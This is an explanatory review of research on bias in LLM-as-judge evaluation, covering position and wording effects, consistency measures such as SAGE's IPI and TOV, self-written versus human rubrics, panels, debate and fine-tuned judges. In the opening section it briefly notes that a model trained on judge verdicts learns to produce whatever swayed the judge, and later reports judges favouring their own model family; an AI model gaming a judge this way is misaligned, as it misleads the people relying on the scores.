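# Methods for reducing context-dependent bias in LLM-as-judge evaluation

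## What an LLM judge is and how context shifts its verdict

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score or compare answers, usually from other language models. It takes a question, one or more answers and an instruction, and returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. LLM judges took over much of this work from human raters because people are slow and expensive. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, work poorly for open-ended questions.

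Public leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rank models by a judge's verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other uses. During training, the verdict serves as a reward, and when a finished model drafts several answers to one question, the judge picks which to keep. Some of the inconsistency in a judge's verdicts may cancel out over thousands of leaderboard comparisons, but a model trained on those verdicts learns to produce whatever swayed the judge.

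*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges. Using 80 two-turn questions called MT-Bench, it found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons without ties, while two humans agreed on 81%. It also described biases that later work has continued to study. Judges favoured answers in a certain position, longer answers and perhaps their own answers, though the data were inconclusive on the last point. GPT-4, the most consistent of the three judges, gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped for only 65% of pairs of very similar answers.

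### Two ways of asking

In a pairwise comparison the judge sees two answers to one question and says which is better, or that they tie. A short prompt for it might read:

> Here are a user's question and two answers, A and B. Decide which answer helps the user more, considering accuracy, relevance and detail. Ignore the order of the answers. Give a brief reason, then write A, B or TIE.

In separate scoring, also called pointwise, direct or absolute scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a number, say from 1 to 10. When the judge compares answers, telling it to ignore their order, as in the prompt above, does not eliminate order bias. GPT-4's 65% came from the default MT-Bench prompt, which included a similar instruction.

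Comparing answers in pairs quickly increases the number of judgments needed. Ten answers make 45 pairs, or 90 judgments if each pair is judged in both orders, while scoring each answer separately takes only ten. But with separate scoring, two answers of slightly different quality may well get the same score. The two methods also don't always agree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 and still not reliably pick the first when it sees both. Comparisons can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

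Either format can come with a rubric, a written list of criteria for the judge to apply. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. With a holistic rubric, the judge gives one overall judgment. With an analytic rubric, it gives separate scores for criteria such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the answer give a time in minutes?" The MT-Bench prompt lists factors such as helpfulness, depth and creativity but doesn't specify their weights, so the judge can weigh them differently from one pair to the next.

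### The same answers in a different setting

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Answer A is "Ten minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." Answer B is "About ten minutes for a medium egg, a little more for a large one, and longer in the mountains, where water boils at a lower temperature." An LLM judge reads A, then B, and picks A.

Context-dependent bias is a change in the verdict on the same answers caused by something irrelevant to their quality. The simplest case is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer for its place in the prompt. A judge with this bias might pick A when A comes first and B when B comes first. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after a swap. It tends to be lower for stronger judges, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more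 accurate judges in its panel.

The wording of the request can also change the verdict. A judge might prefer A when asked "Which answer is better?" and B when told "Choose the better answer". In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) built a test from such pairs of instructions. In one pair, the first version asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second whether it is "accurate". In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a stylistic rewrite of the prompt changed a judge's most frequent answer in 5 of 20 cases. All such tests assume that the two wordings ask for the same thing, as Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge. If they don't, a judge that answers both correctly looks unstable.

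The rival answer can also change the verdict. If a third answer, C, just says "Ten minutes," the judge might prefer A to B because A is brief, B to C because B is thorough, and C to A because C is briefer still. No single criterion produces that cycle. The judge changes its standard depending on the pair, which Feng and colleagues call situational preference. The choice of rival matters in practice because some leaderboards compare every model with one fixed set of answers, known as the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compares good and bad anchors and finds that the choice shifts the ranking's correlation with human judgments by 0.181 to 0.305, depending on the judge. This effect is comparable to that of changing the judge model, and often larger.

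The last kind of context is remarks around the answers. The judge can switch to B when a line above it says that a professional chef wrote it or that most readers preferred it. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists these as authority bias and bandwagon bias. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tests labels that give an answer's supposed author (a human, a language model, or an expert) or its supposed date (1950 or 2025). In an experiment, a label about expert authorship carries no information because the experimenter can attach it to either answer, and the judge has the full text to read anyway. Outside the laboratory, expert authorship is often decent evidence of quality.

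### Fixed tastes, and context that should count

A judge that always picks the longer answer would pick B over A in either order and under either wording, and its ranking of the three egg answers (B, A, C) would contain no circle. Its bias toward length does not depend on context, so reshuffling would not reveal it.

Length is the standard example of such a preference, though its measured strength depends on the test. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found a correlation of under 0.011 between the length difference of two answers and the verdict for all 21 judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* used a harsher test, adding harmless filler to answers, and found bias scores of 0.547 for a small Qwen model and roughly 0.13 for MiniMax models. Padding can evidently sway a judge even when length has little effect on its verdicts on ordinary answers.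 *Judging the Judges* (2026) adds that the bias varies by model family, so a correction tuned on one provider's models may not suit another's.

Researchers have since found other biases in LLM judges. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers with the same substantive content, one of which had citation-like markings added. On questions from the HotpotQA dataset, GPT-5.5 chose the version with the markings 85.8% of the time, while Claude and DeepSeek judges chose it about half the time.

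A judge may also favour answers from itself or its model family, a tendency called self-preference. This is hard to measure because a Llama judge that often picks Llama answers may be right that they are better. To address this, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, held the answers' family fixed and tested whether the judge from that family favoured them more than other judges did. It did in all four open-weight families they tested, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

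A judge's fixed preferences cannot always be clearly separated from the effects of context. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave judges answers that differed only in features such as an assertive tone. The judges tended to prefer the assertive answer when they compared two side by side, but usually gave both the same score when they rated them separately. They may have had this preference all along and shown it only when they had another answer to compare.

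Some context should change the verdict. If the user adds "I live at 3,000 metres", B becomes the better answer, and a judge that still picks A is wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn this into a two-part test in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*: a judge should change its verdict when an edit changes the correct verdict, and keep it otherwise. Whether an edit should change the verdict depends on the criterion. Rewriting an answer in a more formal tone is relevant if the judge is grading tone, but not if it is checking whether claims go beyond their evidence.

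A judge can keep its verdict when irrelevant details change and still fail to respond when relevant ones do. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on scientific claims that overreach their evidence, and compared them at settings where each kept its verdict through at least 90% of irrelevant edits. At those settings, the judges kept their verdicts through 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but responded to only 31.9% of the relevant ones. A remedy that stops a judge's verdict from shifting could therefore also stop it from responding to relevant changes.

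### Consistency, accuracy and agreement

Consistency is how often a judge gives the same verdict when only irrelevant details change. Accuracy is how often its verdicts match reference labels, which usually come from people, though some test sets use questions with an objectively correct answer. Agreement between judges is how often two judges reach the same verdict, and measuring it requires no reference labels.

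The invented verdicts below show how little the first two have to do with each other.

| Answer pair | Human label | Judge X, A first | Judge X, B first | Judge Y, A first | Judge Y, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | B | A | B |
| 2 | B | A | A | A | B |
| 3 | A | B | B | A | B |
| 4 | B | A | A | A | B |

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Suppose judges X and Y each compare four pairs of answers, once in each order. Judge X picks the same wrong answer in both orders on every pair, so its consistency is 100% and its accuracy is 0%. Judge Y always picks the answer shown first, so its two verdicts conflict on every pair, but half of its eight verdicts are correct. Agreement between judges doesn't establish accuracy either, since a third judge that made the same mistakes as X would agree with X perfectly. Panels of judges have a milder form of this problem because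 models often err on the same items, so their votes are not independent.

Y's 50% is also what coin-flipping would earn, which is why many studies correct for chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common labels p_e is 0.5, so a judge that matches the labels 85% of the time has a κ of 0.7. Judge Y has a κ of zero.

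Consistency also depends on what the tester varies. Judge Y gives the same verdicts each time it is rerun on the same prompts in the same order, so it appears flawless. Norman and colleagues found a similar pattern in two real judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scored above 0.95 on repeated runs, but their rates of choosing the first-listed answer were 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split.

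LLM judges also make repeatable errors when they score items separately. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B repeated its score exactly 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores tracked human ratings less well than Qwen's. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, each judge was too harsh or too lenient in its own way, so averaging its repeated scores made the estimate more precise but did not remove the bias.

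### The families of remedy

One approach is to fix the criteria before the judge compares any answers, using a rubric that either people write or the judge writes from the question alone. Another is to repeat the judgment with a different answer order, wording or judge model, then average the verdicts or declare a tie if they conflict. Researchers can also have the judge score each answer separately, so that other answers can't shift its standard. If remarks around the answers bias the judge, researchers can remove the misleading information or tell the judge to ignore it. They can also train the judge, for example on pairs of answers shown in both orders with the same correct verdict.

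## Consistency tests that need no human labels

If a judge prefers A to B in one order and B to A in the other, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, and we can tell without a human label. The same is true of a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Long before language models existed, Kendall and Smith counted such circles to test how reliable judges were in comparison experiments, as *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) recounts. The same count works for LLM judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, the rate of circular preferences was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

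Feng and colleagues built SAGE (Self-Assessing Gauge for Evaluators), the most detailed test of this kind. They also tested a simple remedy for situational preference, in which the judge writes its criteria once per question and reuses them for every pair of answers.

SAGE uses no human labels, partly because people disagree with each other, miss small errors in long answers and favour answers that match their own false beliefs. The other reason is cost. The SAGE paper estimates that people would need about 100 days and $82,000 to repeat one run, while a cheap model does it in under an hour for less than $7.

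### How SAGE works

SAGE has 650 questions. Some come from RewardBench2, a benchmark with reference labels, and cover factuality, focus, mathematics, safety and precise instruction-following. The rest come from WildChat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six answers, which make 15 pairs, and the judge compares each pair in both orders. That gives 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 in a full run. The prompt is much like MT-Bench's, and the judge explains its choice before answering A, B or a tie.

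There are two sets of answers. In the easy set, six models of very different strength, from Gemini-2.5-Pro down to Llama-3.2-1B, wrote one answer each. This resembles a leaderboard, where a judge compares different models. In the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six answers. This resembles training, or picking the best of several drafts, where all the answers come from one model and differ only slightly.

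Feng and colleagues checked that the hard set really is harder. Twenty graduate-level researchers took 7.3 minutes on average to compare two answers from the easy set and 10.4 minutes to compare two from the hard set. When a Qwen model of similar ability wrote the hard answers instead of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a judge's scores changed by only about 0.5%, so the difficulty doesn't come from one model's style.

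### Two measures of inconsistency

Let y_ij be the verdict when answer i comes first and answer j second: 1 if the judge prefers i, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. A judge that ignores order always has y_ij = −y_ji. Intra-Pair Instability (IPI) is the share of pairs for which this fails. For n answers to a question Q,

IPI(Q) = (number of pairs with y_ij ≠ −y_ji) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge's verdict changes when the two responses are swapped, counting a change from a win to a tie as a flip. It also includes some random noise, since a judge may change its verdict on a second run even without a swap.

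Weak Total Order Violation (TOV) measures how far the whole set of verdicts is from any possible ranking. The ranking may contain ties but no circles. TOV is the smallest number of verdicts that one would have to change to make them all fit some ranking:

TOV(Q) = min over rankings O of Σ [y_ij ≠ p_ij(O)].

Here p_ij(O) is the verdict that ranking O implies, and each bracket equals 1 if the two verdicts in it differ and 0 if they match. The sum runs over both orders of every pair, so each pair contributes two verdicts.

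A judge comparing the three egg answers from the previous section might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever answer in each pair comes first.

| Pair | Winner in one order | Winner after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| C and A | C | C |

No pair flips, so IPI is 0/3 = 0. But every ranking contradicts at least one row, and each row holds two verdicts. The ranking A, B, C contradicts only the third row, where both verdicts would have to change from C to A, so TOV is 2.

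A judge might prefer both A and B to C in either order, but pick whichever of A and B comes first. Its verdict flips on one of the three pairs, so IPI is 1/3. Changing one of the two conflicting verdicts produces a consistent ranking, so TOV is 1. Each order flip adds at least 1 to TOV because the two verdicts cannot both fit the same ranking. With SAGE's 15 pairs, TOV is therefore at least 15 × IPI.

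*TrustJudge* (2025) instead uses a non-transitivity ratio, the share of groups of k answers that contain a contradiction. For k = 3, the egg judge scores 1 out of 1. The ratio measures how common contradictions are, while TOV measures how many verdicts one would have to change to remove them.

### How the judges and people scored

Feng and colleagues tested thirteen LLM judges, all released in 2024 or 2025. The table shows results for five of them and for the human annotators. The last column shows the lowest possible TOV given the IPI on the hard set.

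| Judge | IPI, easy | TOV, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, hard | 15 × IPI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.072 | 1.091 | 0.250 | 4.079 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 1.485 | 0.331 | 5.183 | 4.97 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 2.158 | 0.436 | 6.700 | 6.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 2.496 | 0.502 | 7.865 | 7.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 3.410 | 0.573 | 8.869 | 8.60 |
| Human annotators | 0.145 | 2.239 | 0.332 | 6.523 | 4.98 |

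Every judge did much worse on the hard set, where inconsistency was typically about three times as high. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most consistent judge on both sets but still gave conflicting verdicts on a quarter of the hard pairs. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5 also failed on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the results table lists an inconsistency score of 0.436 for GPT-5-Chat.

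Random noise explains only a small part of this inconsistency. In a separate check, Feng and colleagues had a judge repeat its verdict 20 times on each of 800 pairs and concluded that a new verdict matches the judge's most common one at least 97% of the time. If two verdicts each differ from the most common one 3% of the time, chance alone would make them conflict on at most about 6% of pairs, far below the rates on the hard set. The order of the answers probably explains most of the rest.

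The human figures come from 20 graduate students who judged answers to a sample of 50 questions. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The human IPI therefore measures disagreement between two people, while a model's IPI measures its disagreement with itself. Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard. The human IPI of 0.332 does show that people often disagree about close answers, but not that a person is less consistent than Gemini-2.5-Pro.

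The last column also shows that TOV adds little to IPI. On the hard set, order flips alone make 89% to 98% of each LLM judge's TOV unavoidable. For the human annotators the share is 76%, perhaps because different people apply different standards. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found a similar overlap in another set of judges, with a correlation of 0.928 between its measures of order inconsistency and of contradictions among three texts. A judge that does well on both of SAGE's measures has therefore passed little more than one test.

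### Writing one rubric per question

Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to situational preference, in which the judge changes its standard from one pair of answers to the next. They argue that a good judge first works out what the question requires, regardless of which answers it is shown. To test this, they had the judge write down its criteria and then apply the same list to every pair.

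For the egg question, the judge might write:

> 1. The time must be correct.
> 2. Prefer an answer that mentions what changes the time, such as the size of the egg.
> 3. If the answers are still equal, prefer the shorter one.

The evaluation program saves this rubric and adds it to the prompt for each pair, in both orders. B now beats A and C on the second criterion, and C beats A on the third. The judgments no longer form a circle, and the ranking is B, C, A. With six answers, the method needs one call in addition to the thirty judgments, and the prompts are slightly longer.

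Feng and colleagues report that this reduced IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. They don't name the judge in the text, but their chart shows the rubric result next to three reasoning settings of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the hard set. The table's two right-hand columns are calculated from the chart's figures.

| Setting | IPI | TOV | 15 × IPI | TOV above that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
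| Low reasoning | 0.427 | 6.726 | 6.41 | 0.32 |
| Medium reasoning | 0.413 | 6.505 | 6.20 | 0.31 |
| High reasoning | 0.416 | 6.590 | 6.24 | 0.35 |
| Self-written rubric | 0.358 | 5.988 | 5.37 | 0.62 |

The reported percentages match a comparison with the low setting. Compared with the high setting, the rubric's advantage is about 14% in IPI and 9% in TOV.

The appendix contains the prompts for the main experiment and several variants, but none for writing or applying the rubric, so it is unclear whether the judge saw any answers while writing its criteria or whether the prompt changed how it handled ties. The paper also doesn't give the reasoning setting for the rubric run.

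### Do fixed criteria explain the gain?

The rubric lowered the IPI modestly, from 0.427 to 0.358, which means that about 5.4 of the 15 pairs per question got conflicting verdicts instead of 6.4. If situational preference caused most of the inconsistency, and the rubric removed it, the drop should have been much larger. The judge may still have read the same rubric differently from pair to pair, but then the experiment can't show how much of the inconsistency comes from shifting criteria.

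The hypothesis also doesn't fit IPI, the measure that improved most. IPI compares two verdicts on the same two answers, so a change of criteria from one pair to another cannot affect it. The egg judge is a clear case of situational preference, yet its IPI is zero. One could extend the hypothesis to cover order flips by supposing that a judge starts to value brevity when it reads a short answer first, and detail when it reads a thorough answer first. A rubric written in advance might prevent that. But this version predicts the same thing as ordinary position bias, and SAGE's measures can't distinguish the two.

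With the rubric, the last column of the table, the part of TOV that order flips don't force, rose from 0.32 to 0.62. A drop would have been the clearest sign that the rubric stopped the judge's criteria from shifting between pairs. The rise doesn't prove that the rubric made the criteria less steady. When a pair flips, a ranking can put either answer first by changing one judgment, so flips can hide contradictions elsewhere, and a judge that flips less often may reveal contradictions that were already there. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the criteria became steadier across pairs.

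The drop in IPI could also come from extra reasoning, since writing a rubric makes the model think about the question before it judges. The chart offers some evidence that longer thinking alone doesn't explain the drop, because going from low to medium or high reasoning reduced IPI by only about 3%. But thinking about the question might still help more than the same amount of thinking about the answers, even if the judge never saw its rubric again.

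The other explanation is that the rubric leads the judge to declare more ties. Two answers from the same model may well meet every item on a rubric, so a judge that used to pick whichever answer came first might now declare a tie in both orders, which would lower IPI. More ties would also fit the rise in the last column, because a judge that ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C is inconsistent. A tie may be the right verdict on close pairs, so this could be a real improvement, but it would have little to do with situational preference. Feng and colleagues don't report how often the judge declared ties with and without the rubric.

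A better test would compare one rubric reused for all pairs with a fresh rubric for each pair, both written by the judge from the question alone. Both versions involve the same kind of reasoning, but only the reused rubric keeps the criteria constant across pairs. If fresh rubrics worked just as well, constant criteria would not be the reason for the gain. The SAGE study doesn't include this comparison, and its rubric result seems to rest on a single judge model.

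### Does a consistent judge make fewer mistakes?

A judge that declares every pair a tie has an IPI of 0 and a TOV of 0, so a judge can score perfectly on both measures and still be useless.

Feng and colleagues have two replies, the first of which is logical. If the correct verdicts form a ranking, and at least four of a judge's verdicts would have to change to produce any ranking, the judge must have made at least four mistakes. TOV therefore sets a minimum on the number of errors but no maximum, which is why the judge that always declares a tie can score so well.

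Their second reply is that the measures track accuracy in practice. They compared the thirteen judges' SAGE scores with their error rates on two benchmarks with reference labels. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where one answer is correct and the other only looks attractive, the rank correlation with error rates was 0.802 for IPI and 0.791 for TOV. On RewardBench2, it was 0.890 and 0.879. Real judges evidently don't get low scores by constantly declaring ties. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* similarly found that more accurate judges flipped less, with a correlation of −0.957 between LLMBar accuracy and flip rate across its eight judges.

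Brocai and Becker disagree about how much overall consistency reveals. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking. It gives each item i a strength θ_i, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)).

If two items differ in strength by 0.1, the better one wins 52% of the time, so a flip is almost expected. If they differ by 3, it wins 95% of the time, and a flip is good evidence that the judge erred. A flip changes the log-likelihood of a verdict by the size of the gap, so flips between close items have little effect on a ranking. But a simple flip rate weights all flips equally, even though most of them come from close pairs.

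In a simulation, every judge agreed with human verdicts exactly 60% of the time, and the judges differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Those that made more errors on pairs far apart in quality recovered the human ranking less accurately.

Six LLM judges then compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality, with 200 texts of each kind, giving twelve combinations of judge and text collection. The rank correlation between a judge's overall consistency and the accuracy of its ranking was 0.559, which was not statistically significant. The correlation was 0.897 for the quarter of pairs furthest apart in human ratings and 0.245 for the closest quarter. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, kept its verdict on only 22% of the readability pairs after a swap, while GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict on 78%. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking, at 0.676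 and 0.691.

This is weaker evidence against SAGE than it might seem. Brocai and Becker had only twelve data points and acknowledge that their test could miss a moderate correlation. A correlation of 0.559 is also well above zero. They measured the accuracy of whole rankings, while Feng and colleagues measured mistakes on individual items, where a wrong verdict counts in full. Brocai and Becker also used texts from schools rather than chatbots.

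Their argument does affect how to read the rubric result, because that result comes from the hard set, where most pairs are close. Fixing flips on such pairs may hardly change a leaderboard, though it matters more for training or for choosing between similar drafts. Some flips may also reflect real indecision, as Brocai and Becker suggest, though SAGE's prompt allowed the judge to declare a tie.

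The correlations also compare different judges. Stronger models tend to flip less and be right more often, so consistency and accuracy rise together across a group of models. Adding a self-written rubric changes how a single model judges. It could make that model more consistent by improving its judgments, or by leading it to make the same mistake in both orders. In the second case, IPI would fall but accuracy would not improve. Only a test of self-written rubrics against reference labels can show which explanation is correct.

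### More reasoning, or less

Feng and colleagues tried several other remedies on the same questions, with mixed results for reasoning. They describe an improvement from low to high reasoning in gpt-oss-120b, but high did slightly worse than medium, and all three settings were within 0.014 of each other in IPI.

When told to give a verdict without any explanation, most of the thirteen judges became less consistent on the easy set, and Llama-3.1-8B's IPI rose by 65%. On the hard set the effect depended on the model. The IPI of Qwen3-30B rose from 0.413 to 0.649, but DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.467 to 0.349 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.502 to 0.417. Asking for an explanation is therefore not always a safe default. Explaining may help a weak judge check its verdict but lead another judge to rationalize a preference between two nearly equal answers, though this is only a guess.

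### Panels of judges

In a panel, several models judge the same pair separately and a program combines their verdicts. Feng and colleagues compared each of two three-model panels with its most consistent member.

| Panel | IPI, easy | TOV, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models, best member | 0.072 | 1.091 | 0.250 | 4.079 |
| Stronger models, combined | 0.067 | 1.022 | 0.245 | 3.897 |
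| Weaker models, best member | 0.133 | 2.091 | 0.415 | 6.571 |
| Weaker models, combined | 0.116 | 1.769 | 0.400 | 6.448 |

Feng and colleagues report improvements of up to 15%, which matches the drop in the weaker panel's TOV on the easy set. On the hard set, neither panel improved on its best member by more than about 4%, despite using three times as many calls. A single call to Gemini-2.5-Pro was also far more consistent than the panel of weaker models.

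One likely reason that panels gain so little is that their members' errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this in a panel of nine. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and the usual formula then gives an effective number of independent votes of

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

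Asking the same model several times is even less useful. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, one vote from Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time on LLMBar, and a majority of five was right 48.2%. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three or four judges didn't clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven datasets. A panel can still be worthwhile if nobody knows in advance which judge is best. But combining votes removes random differences and keeps shared errors, so a panel can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

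### Debate

In a debate, judges read each other's arguments before the final verdict. Feng and colleagues used ChatEval, in which one model plays several characters, here a critic, a psychologist and a scientist. With Qwen3-4B, debate raised IPI from 0.129 to 0.334 on the easy set and from 0.386 to 0.651 on the hard set. With Qwen3-30B, it raised IPI from 0.180 to 0.261 on the easy set but lowered it from 0.649 to 0.518 on the hard set.

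That one improvement depends on the baseline used. The starting figures match the experiment in which judges gave verdicts without explaining them. When Qwen3-30B explained its verdicts in the ordinary way, its IPI on the hard set was 0.413, better than the debate's 0.518. Feng and colleagues also tested debates with one round instead of two, a different mix of characters, or everyone speaking at once, and all of them did worse than no debate.

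Their transcripts suggest how debates go wrong. In one, the critic confidently but falsely states that no evidence links the Chicxulub asteroid impact to tektites, a kind of natural glass. The other two characters accept the claim and build on it, and the group picks the worse answer. Because the same model plays all the characters, they may lack the independent knowledge to correct each other.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* paired weak judges with strong ones in debates and found that accuracy rose by up to 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. Some of that gain may come from fixing unreadable output, because the program recorded a vote for A whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict and didn't log how often this happened. Even the reported result gives little reason to use debate, since Qwen3-4B reached 89.7% after debating with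 GLM-5.1, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%.

### Judges trained for the task

Another option is a fine-tuned judge, a model trained further on example evaluations. Feng and colleagues compared six of these with their base models. On the hard set, five of the six were more consistent than their base model, with IPI 21% to 35% lower. M-Prometheus-7B had the largest reduction, with an IPI of 0.528 against 0.815 for its base model.

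These percentages are larger than the rubric's 16.1%, but the six models started from much worse scores. The most consistent of them, Skywork-Critic, had an IPI of 0.440, while Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size with no special training as a judge, had 0.388. Training can evidently help a model, but choosing a better base model may help more.

The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, which had a worse IPI on the hard set than its base model (0.757 against 0.687). Feng and colleagues suspect its training data, JudgeLM-100K, a collection of scored answers. In one example, a user asks whether eating too many eggs can cause diarrhoea. The answer "no" gets 2 points out of 10, and a jumble of mostly unrelated questions about dogs, mattresses and sunburn gets 4. A model trained on such scores may learn to reward length. However, the larger JudgeLRM-7B improved on its base model, so bad examples can't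 be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues suggest that a larger model is less affected by noisy data, but they did not test this by training the small model on cleaner examples.

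## Accuracy tests of self-written and human-written criteria

Researchers had judges write their own criteria well before SAGE. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), who built LLMBar, asked the judge to list a few metrics for the question before it compared the answers. Their best prompts combined these metrics with fixed rules and the judge's own draft answer. Accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose, but it is hard to say how much the metrics contributed. In Branch-Solve-Merge, Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023) had the model plan criteria from the question, judge the answers on each criterion separately and then merge the results. They reported up to 26% better agreement with people and up to 50% less position and length bias. Both studies used 2023 models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, and neither compared the model's criteria with human-written criteria for the same questions. In newer tests that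 make this comparison, self-written criteria do badly.

### The pairs and rubrics in RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assembles 1,147 pairs of answers with human preference labels from the existing collections HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench2. About a third of the pairs are general chat, about a quarter are coding, about a quarter are science or maths, and the rest test instruction-following and safety.

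Zhang and colleagues wanted pairs of answers that would mislead a careless judge, so they kept only pairs that met at least one of three conditions. The first was that the request made several demands, some of them unstated. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon, even if the user doesn't say so. The second was that the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. The third was that a group of judge models made at least two reasoning errors when they evaluated the pair.

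Nine annotators then wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the two answers. Two people each wrote a version, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping only what both had agreed on. Each rubric has 2 to 10 yes-or-no items, usually 4 to 6. The team also tried some of the rubrics on answers from outside the benchmark, so they had a little more testing than a rubric that a judge writes and uses immediately.

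### Accuracy with each kind of rubric

Each judge chose between the two answers under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the question alone, and with the human rubric. The last two columns give the differences in percentage points.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written | Human | Self-written over none | Human over self-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 19.0 | 27.1 |
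| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 6.5 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 3.1 | 28.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 4.4 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 1.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 2.4 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 3.1 | 22.1 |

Without a rubric, two judges scored below the 50% that guessing would earn, as one would expect on pairs where the worse answer often looks better. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points from its own rubric, but it had the lowest accuracy without one, and the five strongest judges each gained less than 5 points. Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. Human-written rubrics raised every judge's accuracy by more than 22 points.

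The second step in the table is a cleaner comparison than the first because it changes only the list of criteria. In the first step, the judge's procedure changes too. A judge with a rubric has to mark every item for both answers before it decides, while a judge without one gives an overall verdict. The first gain therefore combines the effect of having criteria with the effect of working through a list.

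Zhang and colleagues also had two people judge 100 random pairs, once with the human rubrics and once with rubrics that Gemini wrote.

| Who judged | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People given Gemini's rubrics did much worse than Gemini given human-written rubrics, so most of the shortfall evidently comes from the criteria rather than the judge's reasoning. However, the nine-point gap between people and Gemini in the first column shows that applying a good rubric also takes skill.

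*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b averaged 83.35% over six runs with human rubrics, close to the 84.7% for human rubrics in the table.

### What the self-written rubrics miss

Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria from five automatic methods with the human-written criteria. They measured rubric recall, the share of human criteria that match at least one generated criterion. Two criteria matched only if they checked the same thing at the same level of detail, so "Is the explanation good?" wouldn't match "Does it mention the boiling time?" A Qwen model did the matching and agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample.

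| Method | Criteria per question | Human criteria found | Generated criteria with no human match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

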